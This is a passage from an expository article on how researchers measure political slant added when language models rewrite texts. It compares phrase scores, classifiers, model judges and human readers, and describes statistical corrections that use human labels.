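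The results also varied by topic. Congressional weights worked well for articles on taxes, health care, climate change and the Middle East, but badly for those on abortion. Topics that were easy to classify within Congress generally carried over to articles, so a researcher can choose suitable topics in advance using only the speeches. Abortion, which Tsirtsis and colleagues included in their study of edited tweets, would be a poor choice for a phrase score.

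The same politicians also use different wording in speeches and press releases. Yan and colleagues compared House members' floor speeches with their press releases. A program trained on the speeches identified a member's party almost perfectly from all of that member's press releases combined, with an AUC of 0.99. But within each party, members whose speeches sounded more conservative were hardly more likely to have conservative-sounding press releases.

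A phrase score can mistake a change of genre for a change of politics, and models often change a text's genre when they rewrite it. A polished version of an angry post may read like a press release, and its score may change for that reason alone.

Yan and colleagues advise "extreme caution", including with phrase counting. But their results for news and encyclopedias are for single articles, and Rozado's comparison with outlet ratings showed that pooled scores can do better. There is less evidence for ordinary writing, and it is less favorable to phrase scores. Wang and colleagues found almost no relation between phrase scores and classifier scores for single Reddit comments. A measurement of added slant will mean little if the phrase score can't separate left-wing authors' originals from right-wing authors' originals on the same topic, so a researcher should check this before measuring any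 rewrites.

### Phrase lists go out of date

Wang and colleagues replaced the 2005 phrase list with one from 2021 to match the year in which they sorted their Reddit authors. The two lists look very different. The 2021 study prints 55 of its most partisan phrases, and only three are among the 120 that Gentzkow and Shapiro print: "Voting Rights Act", "civil rights movement" and "illegal immigration". The full lists may overlap more.

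Many of the phrases refer to passing events, so "Saddam Hussein" and "Justice Priscilla Owen" have given way to "Afghan security forces" and "American rescue plan". Other subjects have moved from one party to the other. "Hate crimes legislation" and "hate crimes law" leaned Republican in 2005, perhaps because a few members repeated a set speech, but "hate crime" leaned Democratic in 2021. "Budget deficit" was a Democratic phrase under a Republican president and "national debt" was a Republican phrase under a Democratic one, so complaining about borrowing may be a sign of opposition more than of ideology.

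Language can shift noticeably within a few years. When Yan and colleagues trained their program on two years of Salon and Townhall articles, its AUC was 0.89 on articles from the following year and declined on articles from later years.

An old list of partisan phrases can miss slant or indicate slant that isn't there. If a model adds "critical race theory" to a text, a score based on a list from 2005 probably won't change. If the model replaces "global war on terror" with "counterterrorism", the same score will move to the left, though the model may only have updated a dated expression.

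Choosing a phrase list is harder when the original texts are much older than the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues used tweets from 2016 but models from 2024 or later, so no list from a single year suits both. One solution is to calculate the added slant twice, once with a list from the originals' period and once with a list from the model's. A shift that appears with both lists is more credible than one that appears with only one.

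### Countries with several parties

A scale that runs from Democrat to Republican doesn't suit a country with five or six parties. *Partisan selective engagement* (Garz, Sörensen and Stone, 2020) adapted the method to Germany by comparing the language of 84 news outlets with that of the main parties. *Media Bias and Polarization* (Casarin, Peruzzi and Steel, 2023) applied that approach to about 200 outlets in France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

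Casarin and colleagues took their party language from Facebook posts in 2015 and 2016. They chose the 100 terms most characteristic of each party, meaning terms it used often and other parties used less. They then measured how similar each outlet's posts were to each party's terms.

Some parties write more like journalists than others do, whatever their politics, and some outlets write more like parties. To correct for this, the researchers used a regression to remove each party's and each outlet's general level of similarity. The remainder, ε_p, shows whether an outlet is closer to party p than these general levels would predict. The outlet's slant is

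Σ ε_p · score_p,

where score_p is the party's position according to political scientists, from 0 for the extreme left to 10 for the extreme right.

The formula is easy to adapt to rewrites. If every original and rewrite goes into the same regression, the parties' general levels cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

added slant = Σ (score_p − average score) · [sim_p(R) − sim_p(O)],

where sim_p is a text's similarity to party p. The weights in the first bracket add up to zero. If a model makes a text sound more like a political press office in general, and its similarity to every party rises equally, the added slant is zero. The American formulas have no such protection against a change of genre.

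In a country with several parties, a single left-right score can miss a political change in the text. Suppose three parties have left-right scores of 2, 5 and 8. Subtracting the average, 5, gives weights of −3, 0 and +3. If an edit raises the text's similarity to both outer parties by 0.02 and lowers its similarity to the centre party by 0.04, the added slant is −0.06 + 0 + 0.06 = 0. The score stays the same even though the text has moved away from the centre. Studies in multi-party countries should therefore report the change in similarity to each party as well as the total.

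It is also unclear how well the text index works. Casarin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between a survey in which people rated outlets from left to right and a measure that combines the text index with data on which outlets share Facebook commenters. When they analysed the two years as a whole, the text index was closely related to this combined measure only in Italy. The relation was weak in France and nearly absent in Germany and Spain. With daily data, it was also clear in France. The commenter data probably account for most of the agreement with the survey, and no such data exist for a rewritten paragraph.

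## Are classifiers, model judges or human readers a better yardstick?

Researchers often test a phrase score against a classifier, a model judge or the opinions of human readers. When the phrase score disagrees with one of these, as it did with classifiers on single Reddit comments, either could be wrong, because all of these measures have weaknesses. In a study of rewriting, the most damaging weaknesses are those that affect rewrites more than originals.

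### When errors don't cancel

In an invented example, readers would call half of 10,000 original texts left-leaning. A model edits the texts without changing their politics, so readers would call half of the rewrites left-leaning too. A classifier correctly labels 90% of the left-leaning texts in both sets. It also mislabels 10% of the other originals and 20% of the other rewrites as left-leaning, perhaps because the left-leaning texts it was trained on were more often polished.

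| | Left-leaning and labelled so | Wrongly labelled left-leaning | All texts labelled left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Rewrites | 45% | 10% | 55% |

Although the classifier labels 90% of the originals and 85% of the rewrites correctly, the study would report a leftward shift of 5 percentage points when there was none, with a standard error of only about 0.7 points.

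Equal errors do less harm. If the classifier wrongly labelled 10% of the other texts in both sets, the false shift would disappear. A real shift from 50% to 60% would then be measured as a shift from 50% to 58%, so the study would understate its size but get the direction right.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, give the general rule for regressions that use a model's labels as the outcome. The bias is what a researcher would get by running the same regression on the labelling errors. In a comparison of originals with rewrites, this means

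bias = average error on rewrites − average error on originals.

In the example, the classifier misses as many left-leaning originals as it wrongly labels left-leaning, so its average error on originals is zero. Its average error on rewrites is +5 points, which accounts for the entire reported shift. Overall accuracy does not measure this difference, so a study should report the errors on originals and rewrites separately.

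### What human readers notice

Researchers usually validate classifiers and model judges against human judgements, so it matters how people judge slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, who compared anonymised responses from 24 language models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Participants saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford GSB, people saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

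The result is more convincing because Republicans and Democrats agreed. If people had simply seen bias against their own side, Democrats would have called the responses right-leaning.

These models were answering questions, so the study had no originals against which to measure added slant. But a head-to-head comparison would suit rewriting well. Researchers could show readers an original and its rewrite in random order and ask which is further left. The share who choose the rewrite would measure how noticeable the change is, but not how large. Even a small change could lead 95% of readers to choose the rewrite if it were obvious.

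Readers also react to things other than slant. In the same project, telling the models to be neutral made them seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans, apparently because the models then used more ambivalent words. Extra hedging can make a text seem fairer even if its facts and arguments stay the same.

Tone can have a similar effect. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, used language models to make news articles neutral or extreme in tone, and balanced or one-sided in framing. About 180 Americans each read one version. Balanced articles seemed more biased when their tone was extreme. The researchers relate this to the hostile media effect, people's tendency to see balanced coverage as biased against their own side. The finding is tentative because only about 45 people read each version, but it suggests that calming an angry article could make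 it seem less slanted without changing the balance of its arguments.

Perceived slant also leaves out whatever readers don't notice. Someone who sees only a summary can't tell that it dropped one side's best argument. Wording can influence people without their noticing, as AP's ban on "illegal immigrant" probably did.

In *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025) had GPT-4o, a now-superseded OpenAI model, edit 11 news articles and write a new article on the same topic as each. Six people rated the texts from −3 (left-leaning) to +3 (right-leaning) without being told which ones a model had worked on.

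| GPT-4o's task | Average shift | Median shift when readers rated the original left-leaning | Median shift when readers rated the original right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the article | −0.008 | +0.71 | −0.75 |
| Write a new article | −0.106 | +0.25 | −1.00 |

The edits had almost no effect on the average slant, but they seem to have pulled articles from both sides towards the middle, which an average doesn't show.

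The evidence for it is weak, though. Of the four median shifts, only the +0.71 is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers also sorted the originals by the same ratings they used to measure the shifts, so some of the movement is probably regression to the mean. The six raters were recruited for convenience, so they can't represent newspaper readers in general.

The same readers rated the edited articles 0.3 points more factual than the originals, and they tended to find politer articles more truthful. An edit can therefore make a text more persuasive to readers without changing how they see its political lean.

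### What classifiers learn

A stance or slant classifier depends on the labels used to train it. Chicago Booth economist Jacob Conway and his co-author Levi Boxell took their labels from politicians. According to Chicago Booth's *The People Behind the Headlines*, they collected over 100,000 articles that elected officials had posted on social media and used them to train RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than those behind chatbots. Given an article's text, the model predicts the probability that a Republican rather than a Democratic politician would share it.

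This method, like Gentzkow and Shapiro's, uses politicians as the standard, but it relies on what politicians share instead of what they say. It also uses the whole text instead of a list of phrases, so reversing an argument could change the score even if every partisan phrase stayed in place.

Conway and Boxell scored millions of articles to find out whether journalists keep their slant when they change jobs. According to ProQuest, they needed a measure sensitive enough to detect differences between one journalist's articles at different outlets. They validated their measure by comparing it and several others with human readers' judgements, and theirs agreed with the readers most closely. They found that journalists kept a significant part of their slant after moving, and that journalists' preferences explained nearly 16% of the variation in slant between outlets.

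Politicians share articles for their topic and source as well as their slant. A Republican may share a story about border crossings regardless of its wording, and may prefer Fox News's version. A classifier trained on such choices can learn to recognise border stories and Fox's house style. Journalists' measured slant stays with them when they change outlets, which suggests that the score doesn't only reflect house style. But journalists can also take their favourite subjects with them, so the score may still partly reflect topic.

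A rewrite usually keeps an article's topic but loses the outlet's house style. If a classifier relies partly on the style of Fox News, and a model replaces that style with its own, the score will move towards the middle even if the politics stay the same. This is a real risk, because classifiers that Yan and colleagues trained on one pair of partisan news sites did much worse on other pairs.

To settle this, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with readers on model-edited articles, not just human-written ones, and see whether the errors are the same. Tsirtsis and colleagues' stance classifiers would need the same check, because they had built them from human texts but used them on edited tweets.

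Researchers who treat a classifier's confidence as a measure of how strong an opinion is can also mistake a change in length for a change in slant. Suppose that a text starts with even odds of being conservative, and that each of its sentences doubles those odds. A text with one such sentence gets a probability of 2/3, or 0.67, and a text with three gets 8/9, or 0.89. A model that expands one sentence into three equally mild ones would then appear to have moved the text 0.22 to the right. A summary that reduces three such sentences to one would appear to have moved the text back toward the center, which would look like compression.

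Real classifiers don't add up evidence this neatly, but the rewritten joke about becoming a vicar suggests the problem occurs in practice. Researchers can limit it by comparing versions of similar length, or by training classifiers on texts that people have graded for strength of opinion.

### Can a language model judge slant?

Model judges need no training examples, so they are easy to apply to new topics. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label the political lean and tone of more than 150,000 news articles from 2024. The model rated each article without information about its publisher, and trained annotators checked a random sample of its output every day.

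Kaeberlein and Alikhani adapted this system to their seven-point scale and gave it the texts their six readers rated. Its accuracy on political lean was only 21% (7 of the 33 texts). It rated almost every neutral article as left-leaning but was fairly accurate on right-leaning ones. This is a poor result for the judge, though six untrained readers are a noisier standard than the trained annotators Haider and colleagues used.

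Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, that models often classify neutral articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. The study of 180,126 human judgements also found that language models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's response as biased.

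Subtracting the original's score from the rewrite's doesn't cancel a judge's leftward error if the judge makes that error only on neutral texts. Suppose the true scores are −1 for left-leaning texts, 0 for neutral and +1 for right-leaning, but the judge gives neutral texts −1. If a model rewrites a left-leaning text as a neutral one, the measured change is 0 instead of +1.

| What the edit does | True added slant | Added slant according to the judge |
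|---|---|---|
| Makes a left-leaning text neutral | +1 | 0 |
| Makes a right-leaning text neutral | −1 | −2 |
| Average of the two | 0 | −1 |

The judge scores pure compression as a shift to the left. Human readers saw roughly pure compression in GPT-4o's edits, so a study that relied on this judge alone could have wrongly concluded that the edits moved the text to the left.

A judge's ratings also depend on the prompt. Ludwig and colleagues had four OpenAI models label 10,000 congressional bills by policy area, with several versions of the prompt. They estimated how a bill's topic related to facts about its sponsor, such as party. Changing the model or the prompt produced very different estimates and could even change their sign. Recognising a bill about health is easier than rating political slant, so slant ratings are unlikely to be more stable. Researchers who try many prompts and report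 only one can end up choosing the result they hoped for.

Model judges may also favour text from their own model family. In a study of rewriting, this bias would affect the ratings of the rewrites but not those of the human originals. Cheng and colleagues ran this risk when they had GPT-4o-mini rate its own rewrites.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models for responses on paired topics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and had four judges rate how even-handed the wording and framing were. The table gives the scores as percentages, with higher scores for more even-handed responses.

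| Model that wrote the responses | Judged by GPT-5.5 | Judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judged by Claude Opus 4.7 | Judged by DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 26.8 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 37.9 | 44.4 | 36.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 33.1 | 44.8 | 37.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 28.7 | 37.5 | 29.8 |

Gemini rated its own responses 8.4 points above the average of the other three models' responses. The other judges also rated Gemini's responses higher, but by only 3.2 points on average. Gemini therefore seems to have favored itself by about 5 points. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 favored itself by about 3 points and Claude by about 1 point, while DeepSeek marked itself down by 1 point.

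The ranking of models can depend on the judge. Phan and colleagues say that it is the same under every judge, and first place does always go to a model they trained themselves. But GPT-5.5 comes third among the six leading commercial and open models under three of the judges and last when Gemini is the judge. A study of rewriting should therefore use judges from several families and report each one's result.

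### Fixing the judge's scale with examples

When a judge rates slant from 1 to 5, the meaning of each score may vary with the topic or the prompt. Phan and colleagues tried to keep the scale consistent by giving the judge two example responses on each topic, one with a subtle left-wing spin and one with a subtle right-wing spin. A response scores 1 if it is about as left-wing as the left example, 3 if it is balanced between the two, and 5 if it is about as right-wing as the right example.

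They first checked whether models could write suitable examples. A judge considered 97.6% of the pairs from Gemini 3.1 Pro distinct enough to use, but only 44.6% of those from GPT-5.5. The left and right versions in GPT-5.5's pairs were often nearly the same. With examples that similar, a trivial edit could move a text from one end of the scale to the other.

The researchers used Gemini's examples to train a small model from Alibaba to give more balanced responses. Its even-handedness score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% when graded by GPT-5.5, which was not the judge in training. The anchored scale therefore measures something that a judge from another model family also scores as balance. But no human wrote or labelled the examples, so it isn't clear that readers would place them at the same points on the scale as the judge does.

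A study of rewriting could use the same two examples for an original and its rewrite, which would keep the scale fixed. But a five-step scale is too coarse to register small shifts in a single text, and a step on abortion may be larger than a step on taxes. Model-written examples may also suit rewrites better than they suit originals, because the rewrites share their style. Phan and colleagues suggest trying examples written and labelled by people, which would remove that advantage.

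### Correcting a cheap measure with human labels

People can't read every text in a large study, but they can read a random sample, and researchers can use it to estimate the cheap measure's errors. Let d̂ be the added slant of a pair according to the cheap measure, and d its added slant according to readers. The corrected estimate is

average of d̂ over all pairs − average of (d̂ − d) over the labelled pairs.

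Suppose a model judge finds an average added slant of −0.10 in 10,000 pairs. Human readers then rate 200 of those pairs, chosen at random. On those 200, the readers' average is −0.02 and the judge's is −0.09, so the judge's average error is −0.07. Subtracting that error from the judge's average for all 10,000 pairs gives a corrected estimate of −0.10 − (−0.07) = −0.03.

The correction also gives a more honest standard error, which is roughly

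√(variance of d̂ / number of pairs + variance of the errors / number of labelled pairs).

If the standard deviation is 0.3 for d̂ and 0.2 for the errors, this comes to 0.014. The uncorrected standard error is 0.003, which makes the judge's −0.10 look certain to differ from zero. The corrected −0.03 is only about two standard errors from zero.

The judge's ratings are still useful. If readers' scores also have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 200 labelled pairs alone would give a standard error of 0.021. Reducing that to 0.014 without the judge would take more than 400 labelled pairs. But if the judge's errors vary more than the readers' scores do, this simple correction gives a larger standard error than ignoring the judge.

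Ludwig and colleagues tested the approach on samples of 5,000 congressional bills, using existing human labels for 250 of them. The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased, while the corrected ones were close to the truth on average. The corrected estimates' 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. These estimates were also more precise than those from the human labels alone, and the results were similar with as few as 125 labels.

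Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a more flexible version called design-based supervised learning. It first trains a program to predict the human label Y from the cheap label and other facts about the text. If g is that prediction, each text then gets the corrected value

Ỹ = g + (R / π)·(Y − g),

where R is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that the researcher would choose that text for labelling. An unlabelled text keeps its prediction. If people label 200 of 10,000 texts, π is 0.02, so each labelled text's error counts 50 times, once for itself and 49 times for texts that nobody labelled. For rewriting, the unit should be the pair, with the added slant as Y.

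Because the formula includes π, researchers can label some kinds of pair more often than others, such as long texts or pairs in which the judge reports a large shift. They must know each pair's probability of selection, and no pair can have a probability of zero.

Egami and colleagues show that even highly accurate labels can produce misleading estimates. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 40% of the time. On a real dataset of 500 texts, a model detected misinformation with 77.6% accuracy, but its estimate of the share of texts containing misinformation was off by 9 percentage points on average. Estimates corrected with 100 human labels were right on average, and their intervals contained the true value 96% of the time.

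Measuring a small shift still takes many labelled pairs. With the figures in the example, a standard error of 0.005 would take about 2,500, or about 1,600 with an unlimited supply of unlabelled pairs. The labelled pairs must also come from the texts under study, because a judge's errors on one model's rewrites may differ from its errors on another's.

The correction can't make the estimate more valid than the human labels. Random disagreement among readers only widens the confidence interval, but a shared tendency to mistake an angry tone for slant biases the estimate. Readers from both parties should therefore rate the pairs without knowing which version is the original.

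For the same reason, correcting a phrase score with readers' ratings turns it from a measure of resemblance to a party's language into an estimate of the slant readers perceive. To check the resemblance, researchers would need texts by politicians whose party is known.

No single measure suits every kind of rewrite, and the cheapest ones need the most text or the most checking.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses or confuses | Cost |
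|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase score | Shifts towards one party's vocabulary | Misses reversed arguments; confuses topic, genre and house style with politics | Very low per text, but needs a lot of text and a current phrase list |
| Citation score | Added, dropped or replaced sources | Misses changes of wording; gives no score to texts without sources | Low with a list of rated sources, higher if people must read each citation |
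| Stance classifier | Changes of position on a chosen proposition | Misses partisan wording that leaves the position alone; confuses clarity with strength of opinion | Low per text, but needs labelled examples for each topic |
| Classifier trained on articles that politicians share | Changes in which party's politicians would share the text | Confuses topic and source with slant | Low per text, after training on a large set of articles |
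| Model judge | Changes in framing and emphasis as well as wording | Results vary with the judge's leanings, the prompt and the model family | Low to moderate, with several judges and prompts |
| Human readers | Slant that people notice | Miss omissions and subtle wording; confuse tone with slant | High, especially with readers from both parties |
| Cheap measure corrected with human labels | The average shift that the labellers would find | Misses whatever the labellers miss; unreliable for single texts | Moderate, from a few hundred labelled pairs to well over a thousand for small shifts |
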